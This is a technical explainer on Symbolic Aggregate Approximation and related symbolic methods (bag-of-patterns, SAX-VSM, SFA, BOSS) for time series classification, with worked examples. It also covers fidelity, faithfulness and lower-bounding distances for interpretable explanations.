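# Explaining time series models with symbols: what Symbolic Aggregate Approximation makes readable and what it loses

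## Why does explaining a time series model call for a vocabulary?

Symbolic Aggregate Approximation (SAX) rewrites a time series, a sequence of numbers ordered in time, as a short string of letters. Data miners have used such strings to search long recordings for recurring patterns. Researchers who study how to explain machine learning models have since adopted them because the letters can serve as a vocabulary for explaining why a model classified a series as it did. The string is shorter than the series and easier to talk about because it leaves out most of the numbers.

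Time series classification is the task of sorting such sequences into classes. In *Evaluating Simplification Algorithms for Interpretability of Time Series Classification* (Marti-Perez, Håvardstun and colleagues, 2025), a dataset pairs each series with a class label, and training produces a mapping from series to labels. A much-used example is ECG200, a set of 200 electrocardiogram traces, each covering one heartbeat measured at 96 instants. According to RDocumentation's *ecg200* page, 133 of the beats are normal and 67 are labelled myocardial infarction, or heart attack. A model is trained on 100 of the beats and then labels the other 100.

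ECG200 belongs to the UCR archive, the standard collection of test datasets in this field. The archive began in 2002 as a small project of Eamonn Keogh's laboratory at the University of California, Riverside, and *The UCR Time Series Archive* (Dau, Bagnall and colleagues, 2018) describes its growth from 16 datasets to 128. Every dataset has one fixed division into training and test series, so two groups running the same method should get the same score. The archive works better for ranking methods than for predicting how they would do in a clinic. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (Swelam, Küken and colleagues, 2026) traces each dataset to its origin and finds only 38 that pose a real task on data sampled over time. It also finds that all 200 beats in ECG200 come from one recording of one patient, so a high score on ECG200 is no evidence of how a method would do on a second patient.

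The simplest classifier in common use is nearest-neighbour classification, which gives a new series the label of the most similar series in the training set. When similarity is measured point by point, this method labels 88 of the 100 ECG200 test beats correctly, according to the error rate Dau and colleagues report. A recurrent neural network processes a series one step at a time and carries an internal state forward. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a recurrent network with gates that control what the state keeps and drops. A transformer, another type of neural network, processes all positions together. Its core operation, attention, computes weights that set how much each position contributes to the representation of every other. Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2023) survey these designs in *Interpretation of Time-Series Deep Models* and note that their builders put performance ahead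 of transparency.

A model that is hard to interpret can still be worth using for its accuracy. *LLMs as Verbal Translation Layer for TSC Explanations* (Martí-Pérez, Bontveit and colleagues, 2026) reports that MiniRocket, a classifier that computes thousands of features with small filters, classified 96% of heartbeats correctly on ECG200, eight percentage points more than nearest-neighbour classification. But nobody can tell from the model why it classified a heartbeat as it did.

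### From scores to words

Suppose a network labels a beat abnormal and a cardiologist wants to know why. A common answer is an attribution, a score for each part of the input saying how much it influenced the output. Zhao and colleagues give the most basic version for a model $f$ and the value $x_t$ at time $t$:

$$I(x_t; f) = \left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_t}\right|$$

The score is large where a small change in the value would have a large effect on the output. In *TimeSliver*, Pandey, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026) want an attribution to go further and score each time point by how far it pushed the model towards its prediction (positive) or away from it (negative).

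For an ECG200 beat, the cardiologist therefore receives 96 scores, or 192 with both signs, and a heartbeat is a short series. *TimePoint* (2025) lists 720 points for each series in Computers, a set of electricity readings from appliances, and 1,639 for each electrocardiogram in CinCECGTorso. A plot can show the scores as a coloured band under the curve, which directs the eye to the high scores but does not explain them in words. The score at instant 47 could be high because of the curve's height there, its slope, or its distance below an earlier peak, and the number would be the same in each case.

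Text is easier to explain because it is already divided into words. If an attribution for a film review puts its highest score on "tedious", the reader already knows the word and would recognise it in another review. The value 0.8 at instant 47 has no such familiar meaning, and the reader would not recognise it in another series. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) on Time Series Data* (Rojat, Puget and colleagues, 2021) adds that people take in a photograph or a page of text at once, but few are used to seeing the world as a line that varies with time. Marti-Perez and colleagues cite an earlier user evaluation in which non-experts could not make use of the freedom a tool gave them to inspect a time series classifier.

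Scoring whole segments of the curve brings an explanation closer to what people notice. The 20 participants interviewed by Martí-Pérez and colleagues (2026) talked about slopes, dips, bumps and speed of recovery, none of which is a property of a single point. But Hahn, Königsfeld and colleagues (2026) observe in *EXCODER* that a segment long enough to show context can hide a brief variation that matters. A highlighted segment also has no name, so stating that the same pattern decided the model's output for beats 12 and 80 requires a rule for when two segments count as the same and a label for what they share.

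Symbolic Aggregate Approximation (SAX) averages the series over equal segments and gives each average a letter according to the range in which it falls. In *Extracting Interpretable Local and Global Representations from Attention on Time Series*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2023) read a three-letter alphabet as *a* for largely negative values, *b* for values close to zero and *c* for largely positive ones. A person can then describe a pattern in a sentence, such as "abnormal beats go from *c* to *a* early on" (an invented example), remember it and check it against a new trace.

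Ordinary language is the obvious alternative to a symbolic vocabulary, and Martí-Pérez and colleagues tested it. They gave a large language model three example curves per class and had it write short rules, with phrases like "slow recovery" and "sharp upward step". Participants then predicted which label MiniRocket would give to ten new series, using the example curves either alone or with the rules. On Chinatown, where the task is to tell weekend from weekday pedestrian counts, agreement with the classifier was 80% without the rules and 93% with them. On ECG200, a heartbeat dataset, agreement rose only from 77% to 79%, while confidence rose from 2.7 to 4.1 on a five-point scale. The percentages are rough because there were only 20 participants, but the gap between confidence and success on ECG200 is hard to dismiss. Participants also complained that some terms were vague near the boundary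 between classes. A SAX letter has a numerical boundary, so two people applying the same rule to the same trace get the same result, though they may not find the rule meaningful.

### Three uses of symbols

Symbols can enter an explanation at different places, and the checks that the explanation needs depend on the place.

**Input to a transparent classifier.** The model works only on letters, in steps that a person can follow. SAX-VSM, which Pandey and colleagues cite as a forerunner of their own system, treats each series as an unordered collection of symbolic words and classifies it by comparing those words with the ones typical of each class. The model itself serves as the explanation, so the explanation cannot misrepresent how the model works. However, the model may make more mistakes than one that uses the original numbers.

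Letters can also be the input to an opaque classifier such as a neural network. Schwenke and Atzmueller convert each series with SAX, map the letters to evenly spaced values (*a*, *b* and *c* become −1, 0 and 1) and train a transformer on the result. Hahn and colleagues mostly use codes learned by a network, each tied to a stretch of 25 time steps, and include SAX as a baseline. Attributions then fall on a few dozen symbols instead of hundreds of points. The network itself is as opaque as before, so someone still has to test whether the attributions are right. Pandey and colleagues point to repeated findings that attention weights, a convenient source of attributions, often fail to match what drove the output.

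**Language of a surrogate.** The original model learned from numbers and stays as it is. A second, simpler model, the surrogate, imitates it in symbols that people can inspect. *ReasonX* (2026), a toolkit for explaining classifiers, shows how to build a surrogate in a few lines of code. The code trains a neural network, records the labels it predicts, and fits a small decision tree to those predictions. It doesn't use the original class labels to fit the tree, because the tree should reproduce the network's behaviour, including its mistakes. *MASCOTS* (2025) uses SAX to explain models that work on numbers. It counts how often each SAX pattern occurs in a series and uses this symbolic form to find counterfactuals, which are small changes to a series that would have changed the model's decision.

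One representation can fill two of these roles. Schwenke and Atzmueller build a table from their transformer's attention weights that records, for each class, how strongly each symbol at each position relates to the others. They use it both as a classifier in its own right and as a stand-in for the transformer. When the transformer mislabels a series, the table can't do both jobs well, because a good classifier would give the correct label and a good stand-in would repeat the transformer's mistake.

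### Accuracy, fidelity, faithfulness and reconstruction error

Accuracy is the share of cases a model labels correctly. It is hard to interpret without a baseline, because a model that labeled every ECG200 beat normal would be right on 133 of 200, or 66.5%.

Fidelity is the share of cases in which a second model or an explanation gives the same output as the original model, right or wrong. Schwenke and Atzmueller write it, for an original model $M$, an interpretable model $I$ and a dataset $D$ of $n$ series, as

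$$F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{X \in D} \mathrm{eq}\big(M(X), I(X)\big)$$

where eq is 1 if the two outputs match and 0 if they do not. Accuracy has the same form, with the true label in place of one of the models. That resemblance makes it easy to report one as though it settled the other. The ten invented heartbeats below show why it does not.

| Beat | True label | Original model | Symbolic surrogate | Same output? |
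|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | normal | normal | normal | yes |
| 2 | normal | normal | normal | yes |
| 3 | normal | abnormal | normal | no |
| 4 | normal | normal | normal | yes |
| 5 | normal | normal | abnormal | no |
| 6 | normal | normal | normal | yes |
| 7 | abnormal | normal | abnormal | no |
| 8 | abnormal | abnormal | abnormal | yes |
| 9 | abnormal | abnormal | normal | no |
| 10 | abnormal | abnormal | abnormal | yes |

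Each model makes two mistakes, so both have an accuracy of 80%. They agree on six of the ten beats, so fidelity is 60%. The surrogate classifies beat 3 as normal, so it can't help a doctor understand why the original model classified that beat as abnormal.

Even 60% overstates how well the surrogate matches the model. Both models label six beats normal and four abnormal, so two models that assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree on 52% of beats (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Cohen's kappa, a standard correction, divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here that gives (0.60 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.17, where 1 is perfect agreement. Marti-Perez and colleagues apply the same correction in their 2025 paper to a related measure that they call loyalty. Unlike fidelity, which compares two models on the same input, loyalty is the share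 of series that one model labels the same way before and after the curve is simplified.

High accuracy limits how much two models can disagree. If their accuracies are $p$ and $q$, they must agree on at least $p + q - 1$ of the cases, so the table shows the most that two 80% models can disagree. Two models at 96% must agree on at least 92%.

A surrogate can give the same label as the original model for a different reason. It might call beat 8 abnormal because of an early dip when the original model was responding to a late bump. Faithfulness is the degree to which the parts that an attribution marks as important really drive the model's output. The usual test removes those parts. *Time is Not Enough* (2024) measures how much the classifier's probability for the class falls, on average, when the top-ranked features are removed, and Hahn and colleagues compare such removals with random ones.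 With raw numbers, it is unclear what removal should mean. Setting a stretch to zero is common, but in a series scaled to have mean zero, this produces a flat stretch at the average value, and a model may treat that flat stretch as evidence. Hahn and colleagues avoid this for symbols by training their networks with an extra "unknown" code that marks a gap. Some authors call a removal test "fidelity".

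Reconstruction error is the mean squared difference between the original series and the series rebuilt from its letters. It does not involve a classifier. For example, if the original series is 0, 2, 1, 1 and the letters preserve only the average of each pair, the rebuilt series is 1, 1, 1, 1. The squared differences are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the error is 0.5.

### Three comparisons

The evidence on symbolic explanations therefore comes from three measures. Reconstruction error measures how far the letters depart from the original series. Accuracy measures how often a model's predictions match the true labels. Fidelity measures how closely the symbolic account matches the original model. Accuracy matters most for a transparent classifier that doesn't replace another model, and fidelity matters most for a surrogate. *Faithful and Interpretable Explanations for Complex Ensemble Time Series Forecasts*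 (2025) states that a surrogate's explanations lack meaning unless it reproduces the original model's predictions.

A good or bad result on one comparison does not carry over to the others. Dau and colleagues report that discarding detail helped on CBF, a dataset of simulated shapes buried in noise, with 128 points per series. Nearest-neighbour classification on the raw values has an error rate of 14.8%. Replacing each run of four points with its average, a step SAX also uses, lowered the error rate to 5%. Most of the detail removed by averaging was noise.

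The loss can also set a hard limit on how closely a surrogate can match the original network. If two heartbeats turn into the same word but the network labels them differently, no surrogate whose only input is the word can match the network on both. A finer alphabet or a longer word might separate the two beats, but the string would be harder to read.

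## How does SAX turn numbers into letters?

SAX began as a tool for searching collections of time series too large for a computer's working memory. *Dimensionality Reduction for Fast Similarity Search in Large Time Series Databases* (Keogh, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2000) cites an astronomical database that already held half a terabyte and grew by several gigabytes a day. Reading every series from disk for each search would take too long, so the standard approach was to keep a short approximation of each series in memory, use the approximations to rule out most candidates, and read only the rest in full.

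Letters were attractive because text search and genetics already had fast methods for strings. Lin, Keogh and colleagues (2003), in *A Symbolic Representation of Time Series, with Implications for Streaming Algorithms*, mention suffix trees, which index every ending of a string, and Markov models, which record how likely each symbol is to follow another. Neither works directly on real numbers. Hundreds of papers had already proposed ways to turn a series into symbols, but Lin and colleagues saw three "fatal flaws" in these methods. The strings were as long as the original series. Distances between strings had little to do with distances between the series they represented. Most methods also needed all the data before assigning any symbols, so they could not handle streaming data.

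Lin and colleagues mainly wanted a string shorter than the series and a distance between strings that never exceeds the distance between the original series. These mattered more to them than readability. *Experiencing SAX* (Lin, Keogh and colleagues, 2007), a longer version of the paper, compares SAX with a rival that approximates each series by flat pieces of varying length. It calls SAX a "black box" and the rival "undoubtedly superior in terms of interpretability". By then Lin and colleagues had also built VizTree, a program that draws SAX words as the branches of a tree. For VizTree they reversed the alphabet, so that the letters ran downwards from *a* at the top of the curve. The reversal did not affect distances, because "a letter is just a name" in a distance computation (Tan, Bao and colleagues, 2026, *TT-SAX*).

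### From twelve numbers to four letters

SAX has two settings, the word length $w$ and the alphabet size $a$. Take an invented series of twelve readings,

2, 4, 3, 7, 9, 8, 6, 5, 4, 1, 0, −1

and set $w = 4$ and $a = 4$.

The procedure starts with normalisation, which shifts and rescales the series so that its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. If $\mu$ is the mean of the series and $\sigma$ its standard deviation, each value $x_t$ becomes

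$$x'_t = \frac{x_t - \mu}{\sigma}$$

The twelve readings have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of about 3.03, so 9 becomes 1.65 and −1 becomes −1.65. Lin and colleagues considered this step essential, and wrote in both papers that comparing series with different offsets and amplitudes is "meaningless".

Normalisation amplifies noise in a series that hardly varies. Lin and colleagues give the example of a series with 31 zeros and a single 0.0001, where dividing by the tiny standard deviation turns the 0.0001 into a spike of about 5.5. To avoid this, they assign the middle letter to every segment if the standard deviation before normalisation is below a threshold. A six-letter word over a five-letter alphabet is then *cccccc*. The choice of threshold determines whether a nearly flat recording becomes a flat word or a pattern made of noise.

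The next step cuts the normalised series into $w$ equal segments and averages each one. For a series of $n$ values, the average of segment $i$ is

$$\bar{c}_i = \frac{w}{n} \sum_{j = \frac{n}{w}(i-1)+1}^{\frac{n}{w} i} x'_j$$

Here each segment holds three readings. The segment averages are 3, 8, 5 and 0 in the original units, or −0.33, 1.32, 0.33 and −1.32 after normalisation. Keogh and colleagues introduced this averaging three years before SAX under the name Piecewise Aggregate Approximation (PAA). They argued that neighbouring values in a time series tend to be similar, so one mean can represent a group of them. Averaging discards the detail within each segment, so the readings 7, 9 and 8 would produce the same word in any order.

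If $n$ is not a multiple of $w$, a reading can count towards two segments. With ten readings and three segments, Lin and colleagues give one third of the fourth reading to the first segment and two thirds to the second, so each segment holds three and a third readings.

The last step gives each average a letter. Breakpoints $\beta_1, \dots, \beta_{a-1}$ divide the number line into $a$ ranges, and an average gets the $j$-th letter if

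$$\beta_{j-1} \le \bar{c}_i < \beta_j$$

where $\beta_0$ is minus infinity and $\beta_a$ is plus infinity. Lin and colleagues wanted all letters to be about equally common. They therefore placed the breakpoints so that each range covers an equal area, $1/a$, under the standard normal curve, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. That works exactly only if segment averages follow the curve, and Combettes, Truong and Oudre (2023), in *ASTRIDE*, rejected this assumption for all 86 datasets they tested.

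With four letters the breakpoints are −0.67, 0 and 0.67. The average −0.33 lies between the lowest two and becomes *b*, 1.32 is above them all and becomes *d*, 0.33 becomes *c*, and −1.32 becomes *a*. The word is *bdca*. The same four averages give other words with other alphabets:

| Alphabet size | Breakpoints | Word |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.43, 0.43 | bcba |
| 4 | −0.67, 0, 0.67 | bdca |
| 5 | −0.84, −0.25, 0.25, 0.84 | beda |
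| 6 | −0.97, −0.43, 0, 0.43, 0.97 | cfda |

With a three-letter alphabet, the first and third segments both become *b*, although their averages in the original units are 3 and 5. The highest segment becomes *c*, *d*, *e* or *f* depending on the alphabet size, so a reader needs to know that size to interpret a *c*.

A SAX word takes less storage than the numbers it replaces. Each letter from a four-letter alphabet needs two bits, so *bdca* takes 8 bits, while twelve numbers at 32 bits each take 384. Because the breakpoints come from a fixed table, SAX can also convert a new stretch of data as soon as it arrives, without needing the rest of the dataset.

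Users of current software can easily skip normalisation by accident. The documentation for aeon's *SAX*, a widely available Python implementation, lists defaults of eight segments and four letters, and another default that treats the input as already normalised. If a user kept that last setting and supplied the twelve raw readings with $w = 4$, the software would apply breakpoints meant for normalised data to the raw averages 3, 8, 5 and 0. The resulting word, *dddc*, would no longer show the peak.

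### A distance that never overshoots

The usual distance between two series $Q$ and $C$ of the same length is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between matching points:

$$D(Q, C) = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} (q_i - c_i)^2}$$

SAX needs a substitute that a program can compute from the words alone. Lin and colleagues call theirs MINDIST, because it is the smallest distance the program can be sure of:

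$$\mathrm{MINDIST}(\hat{Q}, \hat{C}) = \sqrt{\frac{n}{w}} \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{w} \mathrm{dist}(\hat{q}_i, \hat{c}_i)^2}$$

Here $\hat{Q}$ and $\hat{C}$ are the two words, and dist is the gap between two letters. If the letters are the $r$-th and $s$-th of the alphabet,

$$\mathrm{dist} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } |r - s| \le 1 \\ \beta_{\max(r,s)-1} - \beta_{\min(r,s)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

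The distance between two letters is the gap from the top of the lower letter's range to the bottom of the higher letter's range. With four letters, *a* and *c* are 0.67 apart, as are *b* and *d*, and *a* and *d* are 1.34 apart. All other pairs have distance zero.

MINDIST can never be larger than the Euclidean distance between the two normalised series. The proof has one part for the averaging and another for the letters. Let $d_1, \dots, d_m$ be the differences between the two series at the $m = n/w$ points of one segment, and $\bar{d}$ their mean, which is also the difference between the two segment averages. Then

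$$\sum_{j=1}^{m} d_j^2 = m\bar{d}^2 + \sum_{j=1}^{m} (d_j - \bar{d})^2 \ge m\bar{d}^2$$

The second sum cannot be negative, so replacing the points with their averages cannot increase the distance. Adding up the segments shows that the distance between the averaged series is at most the Euclidean distance between the original series.

Replacing the averages with letters shrinks the distance again. If one average has the letter *a* and the other has *c*, they must differ by at least the width of the range for *b*, which lies between them. If the letters are *b* and *c*, the averages could be −0.01 and 0.01, or −0.6 and 0.6. The letters are the same in both cases, so the only safe value for the gap is zero. This argument doesn't depend on the normal curve, so any ordered set of breakpoints gives a valid bound. Lin and colleagues note that badly fitting breakpoints make a search slower but don't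 make its results wrong.

Two more series show how much the bound can vary. The first is the example turned upside down (8 minus each reading), and the second is the example in reverse order. The table gives their distances from the original after normalisation.

| Compared series | Word | Euclidean distance | Distance between segment averages | MINDIST from *bdca* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upside down | cabd | 6.93 | 6.67 | 3.28 |
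| Backwards | acdb | 3.56 | 3.43 | 0 |

The backwards series differs from the original in all four letters, but MINDIST is still zero because each letter has moved only one place in the alphabet, and MINDIST treats neighbouring letters as zero distance apart. For the same reason, *bdca* and *acba* are at distance zero although three of their letters differ. (No normalised series has the word *acba*, because its four averages must add up to zero, and averages in the ranges for those letters can't.) In both comparisons, averaging removes little of the distance, and converting the averages to letters removes most or all of the rest.

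Combettes and colleagues point out that MINDIST is therefore not a true metric, because a true metric gives a distance of zero only to identical words. MINDIST also breaks the rule that a detour can't be shorter than the direct route. The distance is zero from *a* to *b* and from *b* to *c*, but 0.67 from *a* to *c*. Combettes and colleagues warn that a classifier using MINDIST can mislabel series because MINDIST treats neighbouring letters as equal. With two letters, every distance would be zero, and Lin and colleagues require an alphabet of more than two.

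### What the bound guarantees

Suppose a program looks for every series within distance 3 of the original example. The upside-down series has a MINDIST of 3.28, so its true distance must be more than 3, and the program can discard it without reading it from disk. *Towards a faster symbolic aggregate approximation method* (2013) states the general rule that a search can safely exclude any series whose MINDIST from the query exceeds the search radius. The backwards series has a MINDIST of zero, so the program has to read it in full and discards it only after finding a true distance of 3.56.

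Keogh and colleagues call a case like the backwards series a false alarm, which leads to one unnecessary read. A false dismissal, in which the program discards a series that belongs in the answer, is much worse because nothing later in the search would reveal it. If the distance between words could exceed the true distance, a series at a true distance of 2 might appear to be at 4 and be left out of the results. Keogh and colleagues credit Christos Faloutsos and colleagues with proving that a distance that never overshoots prevents false dismissals. A search that uses such a distance to rule out series, then checks the remaining ones on the original numbers, gives exactly the same answer as one that reads everything.

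A program can get a better bound by keeping the query's segment averages as numbers and using letters only for the stored series. The distance from a number to a letter is zero if the number falls in the letter's range, and otherwise the distance to that range's nearer breakpoint. *Distribution Agnostic Symbolic Representations for Time Series Dimensionality Reduction* (2021) describes this version for SAX. In the example, the bound for the backwards series rises from 0 to 1.80, still too low to exclude it at a radius of 3. *Fast and Exact Similarity Search* (2024) applies the same idea to letters that stand for frequency components of a series.

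The usual advice on alphabet size also comes from work on search. Lin and colleagues measured the tightness of the bound, which is MINDIST divided by the true distance (0.47 for the upside-down series and 0 for the backwards one). They averaged 100,000 trials for each combination of settings, using stretches of 256 points from 50 datasets. Small alphabets gave weak bounds, and adding letters brought diminishing returns. They recommended five to eight letters, partly because each letter then fits in three bits. They did not test whether a person could follow the resulting words, and an alphabet that suits search may be a poor choice for a reader.

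The guarantee is of little help to an explanation because its reader usually has no second step in which to check the numbers. A search program uses the word as a filter and then goes back to the numbers. Even the shape-search system that Tan and colleagues tested in 2026, in which a language model turns a request into a pattern of letters, checks the matching windows on their raw values. But a doctor who reads that a network labelled a beat abnormal because it contains *bdca* has only the word as a reason. The doctor would need to know what the beats with that word have in common, and the bound doesn't establish that. It guarantees that series with very different words are far apart, but series with similar or even identical words may be far apart too.

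Euclidean distance is also the wrong measure for explaining a model. A network can classify one heartbeat as normal and another as abnormal even when their curves are very close, and it can give two heartbeats with distant curves the same label for the same reason. MINDIST, like reconstruction error, doesn't take the network into account.

### Letters without units

SAX normalises a series before assigning letters, which removes its level and scale, so a letter does not correspond to a fixed physical value. Adding 60 to each of the twelve readings gives a series that could be a pulse ranging from 59 to 69 beats per minute. Multiplying the original readings by 10 and adding 100 gives one that could be a pulse ranging from 90 to 190. Both series have the word *bdca*, but the letter *d* begins at about 66 beats per minute in the first and about 160 in the second. A rule such as "the pulse goes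 above 150" therefore cannot be expressed in these letters.

A segment's letter can also change when its readings do not. If the peak in the example changes from 7, 9, 8 to 27, 29, 28 and the other nine readings stay the same, the mean rises from 4 to 9, the standard deviation rises to about 11.1, and the word changes from *bdca* to *bdba*. The third segment still holds 6, 5 and 4, but its average is now below the mean of the series instead of above it. A reader who takes the change from *c* to *b* as a change in that part of the recording will be wrong, because only the peak changed.

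For similarity search, the loss is usually deliberate. Keogh and colleagues subtract the mean because in most applications the offset does not matter when judging whether two curves have the same shape. Subtracting it is less clearly right for an explanation, because the level may have decided the output. *Beyond Tokenization* (2026) deals with this problem in a system that answers questions about time series. The system normalises each series separately, then adds the original mean and standard deviation to the prompt as text, since some questions are about average or maximum values. With the same two numbers, a reader could convert SAX letters into ranges in the original units. In a series with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 3.03, *d* stands for a segment average of about 6.03 or more, but the range would differ for a series with a different mean or standard deviation.

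Another option is to subtract the mean without rescaling. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (2025) recommends this when amplitude is meaningful and full normalisation when unusual behaviour shows mainly in the shape, and chooses between them for each dataset by validation performance. SAX would need new breakpoints if it only subtracted the mean, because the standard table assumes a standard deviation of 1.

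## How do letters become words, counts and a classifier?

When SAX turns a whole series into one word, the first letter always describes the first segment and the last letter the last. This suits heartbeats that are already cut out and aligned. It works badly when the important shape can appear anywhere, or when its frequency matters. *The great time series classification bake off* (Bagnall, Lines and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of recordings of moving worms. Mutant worms keep repeating an unusual move that normal worms rarely make. A long recording of a normal worm will probably still contain the move at least once, so a classifier has to count how often it occurs to tell the two kinds apart.

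Lin and Li (2009) introduced the bag of patterns in *Finding Structural Similarity in Time Series Data Using Bag-of-Patterns Representation*. They borrowed the idea from text search, where a program can compare two documents by how often each word occurs, ignoring the order. A bag of patterns likewise records how often each SAX word occurs in a series, using words from many short, overlapping stretches of it.

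In the earlier example of twelve readings (2, 4, 3, 7, 9, 8, 6, 5, 4, 1, 0, −1), a window of six readings starts at the first reading and moves along one reading at a time. A series of $n$ readings has $n - \ell + 1$ windows of length $\ell$, so this one has seven. The program normalises each window separately, averages it over equal segments and looks up the letter for each average. The example uses three segments per window and three letters, with breakpoints at −0.43 and 0.43.

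| Window | Readings | Segment averages | After normalisation | Word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 4, 3, 7, 9, 8 | 3, 5, 8.5 | −0.95, −0.19, 1.14 | abc |
| 2 | 4, 3, 7, 9, 8, 6 | 3.5, 8, 7 | −1.26, 0.87, 0.39 | acb |
| 3 | 3, 7, 9, 8, 6, 5 | 5, 8.5, 5.5 | −0.68, 1.10, −0.42 | acb |
| 4 | 7, 9, 8, 6, 5, 4 | 8, 7, 4.5 | 0.88, 0.29, −1.17 | cba |
| 5 | 9, 8, 6, 5, 4, 1 | 8.5, 5.5, 2.5 | 1.14, 0, −1.14 | cba |
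| 6 | 8, 6, 5, 4, 1, 0 | 7, 4.5, 0.5 | 1.08, 0.18, −1.26 | cba |
| 7 | 6, 5, 4, 1, 0, −1 | 5.5, 2.5, −0.5 | 1.14, 0, −1.14 | cba |

Because each window has its own mean and standard deviation, a letter can stand for different values even within one series. For example, an average of 7 gets a *b* in window 2, while a lower average of 5.5 gets a *c*, the higher letter, in window 7. The words describe local shapes regardless of height: *abc* is a rise, *acb* a peak and *cba* a fall.

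Neighbouring windows share all but one reading, so they often produce the same word. The word *cba* appears four times in a row only because the fall is long. To keep slow stretches from dominating the count, the program keeps the first word of each run and drops the immediate repeats, which leaves *abc*, *acb* and *cba* with a count of one each. A word that returns later counts again. Schäfer's *The BOSS is concerned with time series classification* gives an example in which a run of *bcc* is followed by *ccc*, *bcc* again and then *bcb*, so *bcc* has a count of two. Dropping repeats also discards duration, so a plateau that lasts 20 windows and one that lasts 200 both add one to the count.

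The bag also discards the order of the words. Suppose two series give these sequences after the repeats are gone:

- *abc acb cba cab*
- *cba cab abc acb*

Both bags contain each word once, so no classifier that works on the bags can tell the two series apart, even though the peak (*acb*) comes before the trough (*cab*) in the first series and after it in the second. The bags record order only within a word, which covers one window. This hardly matters for worms, but a cardiologist who cares whether a dip comes before or after a spike needs a window long enough to hold both.

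Lin and Li's method classifies a new series by finding the training series with the most similar bag. This is nearest-neighbour classification again, and it explains little beyond showing that the two bags are similar. It doesn't identify any word as typical of a class.

### Weights for words

Senin and Malinchik, in *SAX-VSM*, pour the words of all training series of a class into one bag, and then give each word a weight in each class. The weighting comes from document search. In the form that Bagnall and colleagues give, the weight of a word in a class is

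$$\log(1 + tf) \times \log\left(\frac{c}{df}\right)$$

where $tf$ is the word's count in that class, $c$ the number of classes and $df$ the number of classes in which the word occurs at all. A word with a count of zero in a class has a weight of zero there. The first factor grows slowly with the count, so a hundredfold increase in occurrences does not mean a hundredfold increase in weight. The second rewards words that few classes share.

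These invented counts for two classes of heartbeat show the effect, in natural logarithms:

| Word | Count in normal | Count in abnormal | Weight in normal | Weight in abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| acb | 9 | 0 | 1.60 | 0 |
| cba | 500 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| cab | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 |
| abc | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.48 |

The word *cba* is 500 times as common in normal beats as in abnormal ones, which makes it useful for describing a normal beat. But its weight is zero, because it occurs in both classes and log(2/2) is zero. With only two classes, as in ECG200, the second factor is log 2 for a word that occurs in one class and zero for a word that occurs in both. One noisy window in one abnormal training beat is therefore enough to remove *cba* from the explanation, while *abc*, which occurred once in the whole training set, keeps a weight. With more classes, a word can keep a weight if it occurs in some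 but not all of them. A word found in two classes out of three, for example, gets a factor of log 1.5, or about 0.41.

In a larger training set, each word is also more likely to appear in another class. Senin and Malinchik generated up to a million series for each of the three classes of CBF, a simulated dataset. Its shapes are a plateau ("cylinder"), a gradual rise with a sudden drop ("bell") and a sudden rise with a gradual drop ("funnel"). They found 67,324 distinct words, less than a tenth of those possible with seven letters in seven positions, and the longest list of weights for one class had 23,569 entries. They consider this pruning a benefit because it keeps the lists short.

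To classify a new series, the program makes its bag and compares the counts with each class's weights by cosine similarity. If $f_t$ is the count of word $t$ in the series and $v_t$ its weight in the class, the similarity is

$$\frac{\sum_t f_t v_t}{\sqrt{\sum_t f_t^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t v_t^2}}$$

The twelve readings contain *abc*, *acb* and *cba* once each. Their similarity is 0.58 to the normal class and 0.23 to the abnormal class, so the program labels them normal. A reader can trace that result by hand. The word *acb* raised the similarity to the normal class, *abc* raised the similarity to the abnormal class, and *cba* had no weight in either.

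### Letters that stand for frequencies

SAX letters describe the average heights of consecutive segments. Schäfer and Högqvist devised Symbolic Fourier Approximation (SFA) in *SFA* for searching large collections. SFA instead treats a window as a sum of waves and assigns letters to the strengths of the slow ones.

The tool for this is the discrete Fourier transform. For a window with readings $x_0, \dots, x_{\ell-1}$, it computes coefficients

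$$X_u = \frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{k=0}^{\ell-1} x_k\, e^{-2\pi i u k/\ell}$$

The coefficient $X_u$ measures how strongly the window contains a wave that completes $u$ cycles within it. It is a complex number, with a real part for the cosine wave and an imaginary part for the sine wave. $X_0$ is the mean of the window, so dropping it removes the level. SFA keeps only the first few coefficients, which smooths the window because fast jitter is mostly in the later ones.

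To set the breakpoints for each retained number, the program collects that number's values across the training windows and divides them into bins that hold equally many values. In Schäfer's example, the numbers 1.89, −4.73, −4.89 and 0.56 become the word DAAC under a six-letter alphabet. The two As need not stand for the same range, because each position has its own breakpoints. *Interpretable Time Series Classification using Linear Models and Multi-resolution Multi-domain Symbolic Representations* (Le Nguyen, Gsponer and colleagues, 2020) gives the example *dabb*, in which the first *b* covers values from 0.64 to 1.34 and the second covers values from −0.59 to 1.55.

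Each SFA letter also depends on all the readings in the window, so a reader can't match it to one part of the window, as they can match the second letter of a SAX word to the second segment. Schäfer points out one practical advantage of this. Cutting the last letters off an SFA word gives a smoother description of the same window, whereas cutting the last letters off a SAX word loses the end of the window.

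BOSS, short for Bag-of-SFA-Symbols, is Schäfer's classifier built on these words. It slides a window along the series, writes an SFA word for each position, drops immediate repeats and counts the remaining words, as a bag of patterns does. For each dataset, BOSS selects whether to subtract the mean of each window. Schäfer made this adjustable because heartbeats need a common baseline, but the pitch of a birdsong may identify the species.

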